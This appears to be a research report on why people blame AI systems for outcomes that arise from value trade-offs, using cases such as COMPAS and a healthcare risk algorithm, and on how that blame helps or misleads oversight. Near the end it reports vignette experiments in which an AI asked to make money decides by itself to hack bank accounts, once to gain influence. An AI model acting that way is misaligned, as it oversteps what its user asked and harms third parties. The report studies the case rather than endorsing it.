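# Blaming AI for conflicts of values, and what it does to human oversight

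## What it means to blame a machine for a conflict of values

Governments, hospitals and companies use automated systems to help decide who waits in jail for trial, which patients get extra care and when schools open. Some are short formulas and others are large learned models, but people tend to call them all AI. Each system has an objective, which is what people set it to achieve, including the weights and limits they chose. A system's deployer is the organisation that uses it, which is often not the developer that built it.

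People who suffer from a decision may blame the system, and sometimes they are right. A fault is a system's failure to do what its objective requires because of bad data, bad code or a bad model. Other bad outcomes come from value conflicts, in which serving one legitimate aim or group sets back another, however well the system works. A care programme with a hundred places cannot take a hundred and one patients, and a fixed number of buses cannot bring every child to school at the time each family prefers. Somebody has to decide who will lose out. When Boston parents protested in 2017 against an algorithm that had redrawn the city's school start times, they were partly protesting against such a decision. Blame is displaced when it falls on an AI system even though people's choices or actions better explain the outcome.

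Displaced blame would matter for the control of AI if it sent the people who correct these systems looking for a bug when they ought to be reconsidering a choice. That worry joins three claims:

1. People blame the AI system for an outcome they resent.
2. The outcome in fact reflects a value conflict.
3. The misplaced blame then misleads the people who correct the system.

People do not always blame the machine. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), on AI-assisted bail decisions, found that people blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, also found no general difference between AI agents, humans and groups such as corporations. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral*, had participants work with either a human expert or an AI to make ethical decisions about drones in defence and in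 search and rescue. Participants held the AI less responsible than the human, and put part of the responsibility on the AI's programmers and sellers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked Americans to apportion fault as mock jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself in at least one case.

A complaint that blames a machine doesn't always reflect a conflict of values. Sometimes the system really was broken, and the complaint should go to an engineer. Blaming the machine also doesn't mislead a reader who can see past the complaint's wording. A mother who writes that a heartless algorithm has wrecked her mornings may be wrong to blame the algorithm, but she has accurately told the school district that the new start time is hurting her family.

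### Who reads the complaints

Oversight feedback is any signal that people use to correct an AI system. Those who read this feedback differ a good deal in what they can do in response.

| Signal | Who sends it | Who reads it | What that reader can usually change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A person affected | The deployer's staff, sometimes elected officials | The handling of a case; with enough pressure, the objective |
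| Appeal | A person affected | A caseworker, tribunal or judge | The one decision |
| Rating | A user or a paid rater | The developer's training team, or a training program with no human reader | The model's behaviour |
| Audit | An inside or outside examiner | Managers, regulators, the press | Whether and how the deployer uses the system |
| Incident report | Anyone, often a journalist | Editors of an incident database, then researchers and regulators | The public record, and later the rules |
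| Verdict | A judge or jury | The parties, their insurers, other deployers | Who pays, and what the next deployer dares to do |

A caseworker who hears an appeal can reverse a decision but cannot change the weights of the model that produced it. A training team can change almost anything about the model's behaviour, but may see only a score, without the reason for it. Whether misplaced blame does harm therefore depends on which of them receives it. The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which complaints about a decision never reach anyone who can change it.

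The same dispute can also play out in several places. Journalists audited COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants, and its developer, Northpointe, responded publicly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, then listed the dispute as "Northpointe Risk Models". That entry includes ACSH's *ProPublica Is Wrong In Charging Racial Bias In An Algorithm* (2018), so readers find both the accusation and a denial of it.

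### From a bad outcome to blame

To claim that blame is misplaced, one needs an account of how people assign it. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) offers one, the Path Model of Blame. It treats blame as a judgement about an agent, which distinguishes it from anger, which people can feel at the weather, and from the judgement that something bad has happened. Blame also needs warrant. People will accept "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but they expect someone who blames a person to give grounds.

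The process starts when an observer notices that an event has violated some norm. From there the observer works through a series of questions:

1. **Causation.** Did an agent bring the event about? If not, the observer may feel angry, sad or worried, but has nobody to blame.
2. **Intention.** Did the agent do it on purpose? If so, the observer turns to the agent's reasons. Good reasons shrink the blame and bad ones leave it at its maximum.
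3. **Obligation to prevent.** If the agent did not do it on purpose, should the agent have stopped it from happening? A driver, for instance, has an obvious duty not to hit pedestrians.
4. **Capacity to prevent.** Could the agent have foreseen the event and actually stopped it? Observers blame an agent for an unintended harm only if they take both the obligation and the capacity to have been present.

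Malle and colleagues treat this as a default order. An observer who already knows the answer to a later question can skip ahead, and the process may happen quickly and unconsciously. It can also go wrong, since the evidence may be poor and emotion affects judgment.

Malle and colleagues count the cause of a norm violation as an agent only if the norm applies to it and it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour on purpose. A formula that turns questionnaire answers into a number from 1 to 10 plainly does not meet these conditions, though a conversational model is a harder case. So people who blame such a formula are either taking it for more of an agent than it is or using "the algorithm" as shorthand for whoever is responsible for it. Only the first is a mistake about blame, and survey ratings of blame may not show which one is happening.

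The branch at intention matters most for value conflicts. Suppose a deployer knowingly accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. Observers who see the false alarms as the deployer's doing will ask why the deployer accepted them, and will judge the answer. Those who attribute them to the machine will treat them as accidents and ask whether the machine should and could have avoided them, so they never consider the deployer's reasons. In a real value conflict, no machine could prevent all the harm, because no setting spares everyone. People who blame the machine for the harm usually assume that a better one would have caused none. Malle and colleagues do not discuss this case, but this analysis follows fairly directly from their model.

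When the model was published, most of the evidence for it concerned single components, and the first tests of the whole model came from the laboratory that proposed it. Nguyen and colleagues have since tested it on harms from generative AI. They asked participants yes-or-no questions about the causation, obligation and capacity of the victim, the user and the deployer, and then looked at how participants divided the fault. Among pairs of parties who had both caused the harm unintentionally, the party with more obligation and capacity received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, against 57.6% when the researchers reshuffled the shares at random. Under the model, parties with identical answers should receive similar shares, but their shares fell within ten percentage points of each other in only 37.3% of pairs, against 26.9% by chance. The model is thus decent at predicting who gets more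 blame but poor at predicting how much. The ranking also left out the AI system itself, so the study does not show whether people reason about a machine in the same way. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* suggests that they do, and explains the similar blame for AI and humans in its results by similar judgements of what each had caused.

### Blame that lands on the nearest human, or on nobody

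Displaced blame is easy to confuse with two older ideas. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes one, in which responsibility for a failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over the automated system that failed. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

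Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she argues that the designers had hidden the state of the plant from them and that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

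A moral crumple zone shifts blame from the machine to a person, the reverse of displaced blame, but both benefit the same kinds of people. The managers and designers at Three Mile Island escaped attention because the operators were closer to the accident, and a deployer can escape attention because the software is closer to what went wrong.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that nobody can justly be blamed for some of what a machine does if it keeps learning after delivery. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. If an ordinary machine behaves as the manual describes, its operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Matthias then imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, costing the company a lot of money. The lift had changed its own parameters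 to suit the building's traffic, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted what it did.

If that is right about a given case, blaming the machine displaces no blame, because no person deserved any. Blame can be displaced only when a human choice explains the outcome, and one of Matthias's own examples includes such a choice. In it, a system learns to detect lung cancer in microscope images, for use where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers highly improbable but took much less care over false alarms, which can cause patients serious financial, practical and emotional trouble. Matthias counts the false alarms as part of the gap, because the programmer did the best anyone could. But he also writes in a footnote that the programmer "correctly" decided to shift the errors towards the less dangerous kind. A healthy patient who gets a frightening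 result is therefore harmed by a trade-off that somebody chose, quite possibly for excellent reasons, and the patient should be able to hear and dispute those reasons.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS made this kind of trade-off famous. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes that race is not among COMPAS's inputs. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which described software used across the country as "biased against blacks".

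ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to criminal records and looked for new arrests within two years of each score. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low-risk score.

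Northpointe replied that the tool was equally accurate for both groups and that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. ProPublica's own counts largely support this. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

So both sides had their figures right but were answering different questions. A judge wants to know how many of the people with high scores will reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway. In its response to the company, ProPublica reported the view that the score might be unbiased from the judge's standpoint and biased from the defendant's.

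Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two standpoints had to come apart. Four quantities describe how a tool performs in a group:

- *p*, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: of the people the tool rates high risk, the share who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate: of the people who reoffend, the share the tool had rated low risk.
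- FPR, the false positive rate: of the people who do not reoffend, the share the tool had rated high risk.

One equation ties them together:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from arithmetic and holds for any table of predictions and outcomes. For example, a tool might work equally well in two groups of 1,000 people, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend.

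| | Group A (*p* = 0.5) | Group B (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend, and the tool rated them high risk | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone the tool rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| High risk, but did not reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| Everyone who did not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A harmless member of group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a harmless member of group B, even though the tool has not malfunctioned. No repair can remove the gap while the other quantities stay the same. To lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5% with the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 82.5% of the people in group A who go on to reoffend, up from 30%. A more accurate tool would help everyone, though not equally. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates fall to 10% and 2.5%, so the gap is much smaller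 but the ratio is still four to one. As long as the tool makes some false positives and performs equally well in both groups, the ratio depends only on the base rates.

In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. That gap in base rates would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one if both groups had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate. ProPublica found a ratio of about 1.9. Unequal base rates therefore explain most of the disparity, and the rest arises because COMPAS, at ProPublica's cutoff, missed a far smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Chouldechova proved that some imbalance had to exist, but not that it had to be this large.

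ProPublica also found some signs that COMPAS had faults as a predictor. When one of two defendants reoffended, COMPAS had given that defendant the higher score 63.6% of the time, below the 70% that Northpointe itself had cited as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy. High scores also distinguished reoffenders from other defendants somewhat better among white defendants than among Black defendants, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A complaint about COMPAS could therefore be partly about a fault in the tool, but ProPublica's central charge, the unequal false positives, was about a conflict of values.

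By the end of 2016 three other groups of scholars had independently reached the same result, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. They disagreed about what to do. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro and two co-authors proposed equalising the error rates, since otherwise one group bears the burden of the tool's uncertainty. *Fairness in machine learning* argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Chouldechova reworked the interpretation of the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups, but a prediction then no longer meant the same thing for both. She calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the mathematics does not determine which measure of it to choose. Officials in Broward County told ProPublica that neither the investigation nor the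 research had led them to change how they used the scores.

### A test, and a case that defeats it

The COMPAS dispute suggests a way to tell a value conflict from a fault, which is to ask whether a system that met its objective perfectly would have drawn the same complaint. If it would have, the complaint is about the objective, and the people who set that objective should answer it. Otherwise, something in the system failed.

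"Perfectly" here means that the tool fully meets the objective its developer set. A tool that predicted every arrest correctly would produce no false positives in either group, and the dispute would vanish, but no questionnaire can support predictions like that. Northpointe had the more modest objective of producing scores that predict equally well for Black and white defendants. A tool that fully met this objective would still have shown the disparity in false positives that ProPublica reported, so the complaint belongs with the company that chose equal predictive value and the county that chose to use the scores.

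The test does worse on a medical case. Health systems in the United States offer extra care to patients with complex needs, and because places are limited, they use software to choose whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The software used predicted cost as a stand-in for illness. Because Black patients have less access to care, health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients, so their predicted costs understated how ill they were. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

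Whether the complaint about this system concerns a fault or a conflict of values depends on which objective we judge the system by. Its objective was to predict cost, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, which reuses the case, notes that its predictions were equally good for Black and white patients. Even a perfect predictor of cost would have ranked patients in much the same unfair way, so by that objective the system was not at fault and the complaint was about values. But hardly anyone running a care programme wants to find expensive patients for their own sake. They wanted to find the sick ones. A system that did this perfectly would have given no ground for the complaint, so by that objective the system was at fault.

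The test takes the objective as given, but here the objective was what went wrong. Engineers can call the choice of cost as the target a technical error. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* lists it as "label bias", the use of a biased stand-in for what one really wants to predict. Its remedy is, in effect, to ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Statistics can't settle that question, because answering it means deciding what counts as need, and whether the sickest patients, the costliest ones or those who would gain most from the programme have the best claim to a place. Even the repair was a compromise between aims. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer and the researchers built a new version whose target combined predicted cost with predicted chronic illness,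 and on one measure it reduced the bias by 86%.

COMPAS has a milder form of the same problem. It is meant to predict crime, but ProPublica could check it only against arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, policing causes part of the difference in base rates and, through the equation, part of the difference in false positives.

A sensible amendment is to ask the question twice, once about the objective as people wrote it down and once about the purpose they would admit to if pressed. If both answers are the same, the label of fault or value conflict is fairly safe. If they differ, the blame belongs to whoever translated the purpose badly, even though the complaint will almost certainly be about a biased algorithm. In the health case, that complaint did good. Obermeyer and colleagues had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, which is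 weak evidence about an industry. But according to Chicago Booth, when they took the finding to the manufacturer, the company confirmed it on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients and then helped them look for a better target.

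## Why misplaced blame might mislead correction, and why it might inform it

The complaint about the care algorithm worked out well because the researchers who made it had data showing what had gone wrong, and the manufacturer was willing to listen. Most people who blame an algorithm have neither advantage. Scholars have argued for thirty years that such blame makes problems harder to correct, though some have recently begun to defend it.

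### The computer as scapegoat

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made the classic case against blaming computers in 1994 and again in 1996. *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) describes four barriers that keep people from answering for the harm their computer systems do. First, so many people work on a system that it is hard to tell whose work caused the harm. Second, developers attribute errors to "bugs", which people accept as inevitable. Third, software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them. Fourth, people blame the computer.

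People blame computers because computers have taken over jobs once done by people in positions of responsibility, and the blame seems to pass to them with the job. Nissenbaum likens this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) updates her argument for machine learning. It quotes her point that once people have one explanation for an injury, "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated".

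That claim is about attention, so it could be true even if nobody sincerely thought a computer could be guilty of anything. But some people do think so. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students, and six of them (21%) consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The sample is small and old, but these students knew better than most people how programs work.

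One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose malfunctions injured and killed patients. The machine was faulty, so blaming it would at least have led investigators to the fault, and from the code they could have traced who wrote and tested it. In a value conflict, the system is working as designed, so investigators who examine it will find nothing broken. They might then wrongly dismiss the complaint as unfounded, or just change a setting that would have spared the complainant. Either way, nobody has asked who chose the objective or whether they chose well.

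Cooper and colleagues show how reasonable the first mistake can look. Suppose engineers establish that a tumour-detection system is 94% accurate, and it performs at that level in practice. When it misses a patient's tumour, they can reply that it is performing as expected. The 6% error rate then seems like a natural property of the software, although people decided that 94% was good enough. If the patient rejects this answer, the engineers can call the miss a bug, and if the patient rejects that too, they can go back to the overall accuracy.

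Cooper and colleagues accuse Northpointe of a similar move, because the company answered the charge of bias in COMPAS by pointing out that different measures of fairness are incompatible. The accusation seems half right. The incompatibility is real and Northpointe was entitled to mention it, but a proof that no tool can satisfy every measure does not justify the particular measure a company picks. A deployer can therefore admit to a value conflict, blame it on the mathematics, and still avoid discussing its own choice.

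### Complaints that never arrive

Nissenbaum worries that people will look in the wrong place for the cause of a harm. Dan Davies's accountability sinks raise a different worry, that nobody who could act on a complaint will ever hear it. Feedback once meant a repeated process in which the results of one action alter the next. Davies observes in *The Unaccountability Machine* that on company websites it now means a message from the people subject to a decision to those who made it, "of a kind which will probably be ignored". An accountability sink ensures that such messages are ignored. In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, Davies writes that a sink has to "break a link" between the affected person's feedback and the system in order to work.

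Accountability sinks can arise without computers. *Accountability sinks* (250bpm) gives the example of a couple who quarrel about the dishes and agree to take alternate weeks. One of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it isn't their turn. Software makes such sinks easier to create, since a program can take in only the kinds of information its designers provided for. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) makes this point about automated decisions, such as those about loans. A human adviser may be biased, as the post acknowledges, but can at least listen to something the form didn't ask about.

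If the broken link is the real problem, teaching people to blame the right party would do little good, because a precise complaint about a model's weights would disappear as completely as a rant about robots. Displaced blame would then be mostly a symptom of the broken link, since people blame the machine when it is the only party they deal with.

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley disputes the idea that computers are less accountable than people. Hardly anyone can identify all the anonymous strangers who drive one another mad online, or make them behave differently, but when ChatGPT seems to have done the same to a user, everybody knows which company to condemn, and that company can reprogram the product. This is a fair point about famous products run by their developers. It applies less well to a scoring tool that a county has bought from a vendor, because the county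 and the vendor can refer complaints to each other. Even a complaint that reaches the right office can have no effect, as happened with ProPublica's in Broward County.

### Blame as a diagnostic signal

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, accept much of the case against scapegoating. They agree that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, and that treating them as if they were lets institutions escape scrutiny. They also deny that the opacity of modern AI leaves nobody responsible. Investigators can rarely trace every cause of an air accident or a drug's side effects either, yet the people who made the decisions still bear responsibility.

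Their objection is to dismissing the blame. An institution that regards every complaint about AI as irrational has an excuse to ignore them all, and it loses evidence about what went wrong. The theory of scapegoating also gives it no advice on what to do with the complaints it gets. Killoran and Park would have it treat blame as telemetry, meaning data about a failure that can lead investigators back to the users, designers and managers involved. They sort the blame into three "narratives":

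| Narrative | A typical remark | The failure it points to | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | People cannot see how the system reaches its results | Make the system more transparent and explain it better |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The design has taken authority away from people | Give people back a meaningful power to intervene |
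| Condemnation | "it should never allow that to happen" | The outcome breaks a norm that people share | Reconsider the norms behind the system's use, as well as any technical fix |

The article is an opinion piece with no data of its own. Its three narratives draw on earlier work, including Killoran's doctoral dissertation. The first narrative has some separate support. If people blame AI partly because they can't see how it works, explanations should reduce the blame, and in the first of two studies in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) they did. But blame can then fall because a system has become easier to understand, even when its results are as bad as ever. An institution that tracked only the level of blame could wrongly conclude that the system's decisions had improved.

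The scheme has trouble distinguishing faults from value conflicts. Killoran and Park class the remark "something must be wrong inside the algorithm" as ignorance, which they would remedy with more transparency. But the remark is sometimes true, and then the person who makes it needs an engineer to fix the fault. A Black patient who had said it about the care software, for example, would have been close to the truth.

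Value conflicts fit most naturally under condemnation, and the remedy here is a good one, because the institution has to revisit the norms behind the system as well as the code. But Killoran and Park describe condemnation as a reaction to the breach of *shared* norms, and people in a value conflict may share all the relevant norms and still disagree about which should give way. Whichever setting the institution chooses, the people who lose under it will condemn it. Their anger is useful evidence that the choice matters to them, but it doesn't show which setting is right.

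### Reasons to blame a machine anyway

Blame has uses besides diagnosis. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that people have some reason to blame AI systems even if no AI system ever deserves it. They confine the argument to systems that are agents in a minimal sense, which have some representation of how things are, have some goals, and can act on both. That probably excludes a questionnaire score like COMPAS, but they assume that many existing AI systems qualify.

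Altehenger and Menges go through what blame does among humans and ask which functions would still work on a machine. Retribution would not, since it is hard to see how blame could hurt a machine, and they see no value in retribution anyway. Blame could change a machine's behaviour if a human supervisor reviewed the complaints and reprogrammed it where appropriate, or if the system learned from the blame directly. The human review matters a great deal because the supervisor could notice that a complaint is really about a trade-off, whereas a system that learned directly from blame would skip that step.

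Other functions of blame don't depend on the target. People still condemn slaveholders who died long ago, and the discussion is useful to the living. Protest records that some treatment was unacceptable. Blame also shows victims and bystanders which norms the blamer supports. And people can change how they deal with a system by no longer relying on it, much as donors might give less to a charity that has misused their money.

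Altehenger and Menges illustrate several of these points with a self-driving car that puts getting its customers home quickly ahead of the safety of pedestrians. Pedestrians who protest against such a car are objecting to its priorities, which in practice somebody at the company would have set or allowed to develop. So blaming a machine doesn't have to draw attention away from its objective. People who complain that the car cares more about speed than about people's lives may be confused about cars, but they describe the objective quite well. If they complained instead that the car was defective, that information would be lost.

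They concede that blaming an AI system may let "the real culprit", such as the designer or the company, off too easily. They reply, first, that their argument provides only a *pro tanto* reason to blame the machine, one that other reasons can outweigh; second, that sometimes nobody else is to blame; and third, that a bystander sometimes needs to react on the spot, perhaps to show solidarity with a victim, when the real culprit isn't there. The second reply doesn't help with value conflicts over an objective that somebody chose. The other two are reasonable, but they leave open how often blaming the machine protects the culprit, which is what Nissenbaum and her critics disagree about.

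### Whether anyone should answer for a tragic choice

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, denies that it is always good for people to answer for the choices behind a system. Everyone discussed so far has assumed that it is good. He defines a tragic choice as one in which two obligations or values compete and no decision can reconcile them. A doctor who can save only one of two patients faces such a choice, and it leaves what philosophers call a moral remainder.

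Danaher explains the remainder with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man who believes he married on a Friday drops the belief when he learns that the date fell on a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and goes to Aruba, he may go on wishing he had seen New York. Moral conflicts are like conflicts between desires, in that the doctor's sense of having failed the other patient does not go away. Many value conflicts are tragic in this way, but others have a defensible best answer, even though it leaves somebody worse off.

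Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can pretend it isn't tragic, delegate it, or make it themselves and live with the consequences. Delegating to other people moves the burden onto them, and Danaher's example is the distress of the moderators who review offensive material for Facebook. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to one spares other people that burden. But people get the full benefit only if nobody later traces the machine's choice back to them. On this view, blame that stops at the machine can be good because it protects people from guilt and public anger over a decision that had no right answer. Danaher thinks the public is often too eager to punish whoever resolved a dilemma in a way it dislikes.

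He adds that the choice must really be tragic, that the system must be reliable and engage with the competing values, and that people should not delegate so much that their own moral judgement withers. A critic, Ezio Di Nucci, holds that a hospital's managers are as responsible for how a machine allocates resources as they would be if they had allocated them themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice is a different act from making it. For example, two farmers may be right to take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator, whatever the arbitrator decides. More fundamentally, he thinks that people often shouldn't be blamed for tragic choices, so the managers haven't escaped any responsibility they should have kept. To stop companies from presenting self-interested choices as tragic ones, he asks for open deliberation before anyone delegates, and he suggests that insurance funds could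 compensate people for unexpected harm.

The argument has a problem with transparency. Some defenders of algorithms say that algorithms expose trade-offs, because somebody has to write the trade-offs down in a form a computer can use. That would increase the burden of choice, and Danaher answers that designers could sometimes make a system opaque on purpose to hide how it balances the competing values. This would be very bad for oversight, because patients who lost out couldn't dispute the balance, and an examiner would struggle to tell whether the system was working as intended or had gone wrong. Danaher's humane purpose doesn't seem to require opacity. A hospital could publish the weight it gives each value, explain and revise those weights when challenged, and still refuse to punish the people who had to choose them.

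### How much a blamed machine reveals

Nissenbaum disagrees with Killoran and Park partly about a measurable quantity. Blaming the machine is evidence of a fault only if people do it more often after faults than after value conflicts. An example invented for this report shows how much this difference in frequency matters.

Suppose an overseer (anyone who uses feedback to correct a system) receives 1,000 complaints, 30% caused by faults and the rest by value conflicts. People blame the machine in 80% of those caused by faults and 40% of those caused by value conflicts.

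| | Caused by a fault | Caused by a value conflict | Total | Share caused by a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint blames the machine | 240 | 280 | 520 | 46% |
| Complaint does not | 60 | 420 | 480 | 12.5% |
| All complaints | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

The 46% comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(fault | blame) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

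If people blamed the machine equally often whether the cause was a fault or a value conflict, the probability that a blamed machine is faulty would stay at 30%, and blame would carry no information about faults. If the two rates were swapped, with machines blamed more often for value conflicts, that probability would fall to about 18%, which is below the average for all machines.

In the original example, the blame is informative, but an overseer could still make more mistakes by believing it than by ignoring it. Someone who treated every blamed machine as faulty, and every other complaint as a value conflict, would misjudge 280 complaints that blamed the machine and 60 that did not, or 340 in all. Someone who ignored the blame and treated every complaint as a value conflict would misjudge 300. The blame is much more useful for deciding which complaints to investigate first. An engineer with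 time to investigate 520 complaints would find 240 faults by choosing those that blamed the machine, compared with about 156 by choosing at random.

Killoran and Park can be right that blame is a useful signal while Nissenbaum is right that people who take it at face value will be misled. With faults behind 30% of complaints, a blamed machine is more likely than not to be faulty only if people blame the machine more than 2.3 times as often after faults as after trade-offs. The same reasoning applies to the three narratives. "I was ignored" is evidence that a system has taken away people's authority only if people say it more often when that has happened. Killoran and Park do not estimate any of these rates. An experimenter could estimate them by describing the same bad outcome to two groups, telling one that a fault caused it and the other that a trade-off did, and comparing how often each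 group blames the machine.

The example simplifies by assuming that every complaint clearly fits only one of the two labels. Some cases, like the care algorithm, fit either, and an overseer would have to decide how to classify them before counting anything.

### Repairing a trade-off

If the overseer dismisses the 280 complaints in which people blamed a machine for a value conflict, the objective stays as it was. Trying to repair the machine instead can have stranger results.

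Imagine a care programme with 100 places and 200 patients who qualify, 100 with heart disease and 100 with kidney disease. The software's weights give 70 places to heart patients and 30 to kidney patients, so 30 heart patients and 70 kidney patients go without. Half of those who go without complain, 15 of them heart patients and 35 kidney patients. The overseer concludes that the software has a bug affecting kidney patients and adjusts the weights to give them 70 places. Complaints from kidney patients fall to 15, and the overseer records a successful repair, but complaints from heart patients rise to 35. The total is still 50, because 100 patients go without a place under every setting. If the overseer then treats the heart patients' complaints as evidence of another bug and adjusts the weights in the same way, the programme will return to its original allocation.

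If the software instead had a real fault, such as losing files and leaving 20 places empty, fixing it would let in 20 more patients without taking a place from anyone else, and total complaints would fall. An overseer who counts complaints from everyone the system affects, not just from the group that complained first, can therefore roughly tell whether a change fixed a fault or only moved places from one group to another.

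A transfer may still be right. Kidney patients might be sicker or gain more from the programme, in which case they should have more of the places. But the overseer would need to make that argument openly, including to heart patients, because a drop in complaints from kidney patients doesn't show that the transfer is justified.

Counting complaints also works badly when some groups complain less than others. Some people hardly complain at all. Killoran and Park report that families suing the insurer UnitedHealth over its care algorithm allege the company counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. Suppose that half of the heart patients who go without a place complain, but only a tenth of the kidney patients do. The original weights would then produce 22 complaints, 15 from heart patients and 7 from kidney patients. An overseer who kept adjusting the weights to reduce complaints would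 end up giving all 100 places to heart patients and receiving only 10 complaints.

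## Experiments on observers: whom people blame when a machine is involved

How much an overseer can learn from blame depends on when people blame machines. Psychologists have mostly studied this in observers, who judge an outcome they did not cause. An observer typically reads a vignette, a short invented story in which somebody comes to harm, and rates how much blame each party deserves. Researchers then change one detail, such as whether a person or a program turned down a job applicant, and compare the ratings.

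The results seem to contradict each other. Depending on the experiment, observers blame the AI more than its user, blame the human but hardly the AI, or blame everybody. Most of these differences have fairly mundane causes, mainly what the machine does in the story and whom the questionnaire lets people blame.

### An AI that hacks banks

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money. The system does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45, on separate scales from 0 to 100. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the losses and had been better able to foresee them.

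A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered it to hack the banks, the pattern reversed, and the user scored 87 and the AI 47. When the AI chose the hacking, it scored 74 and the user 50. In a third version the AI also chose the goal, reasoning that money would bring it influence, and the scores barely changed (73 for the AI and 49 for the user). Observers seem to care much more about who decided on the crime than about who chose the goal.

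These figures could suggest that people judge AI systems more harshly than humans. To check, Carro and Lagnado showed about 160 other people stories with the roles swapped, in which an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

| Role in the story | Blame when a human fills it | Blame when an AI fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks on those orders | 87 | 47 |
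| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack to get it | 94 | 74 |

The human gets 20 to 40 points more blame in every role. So the AI in the original story drew more blame than its user because it had picked a criminal method, and a person who picked the same method would have drawn even more. The comparison is a little rough because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the second group was about seven years older on average.

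A fourth study added the company that built the AI. In one version, the company had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger, and participants thought it had done about as much to cause the harm as the AI had. Adding the company barely changed their ratings of the AI but lowered their ratings of the user, even though the user in the new story also left the system unsupervised. A fifth study split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Blame on the user who had asked only for money then fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different.

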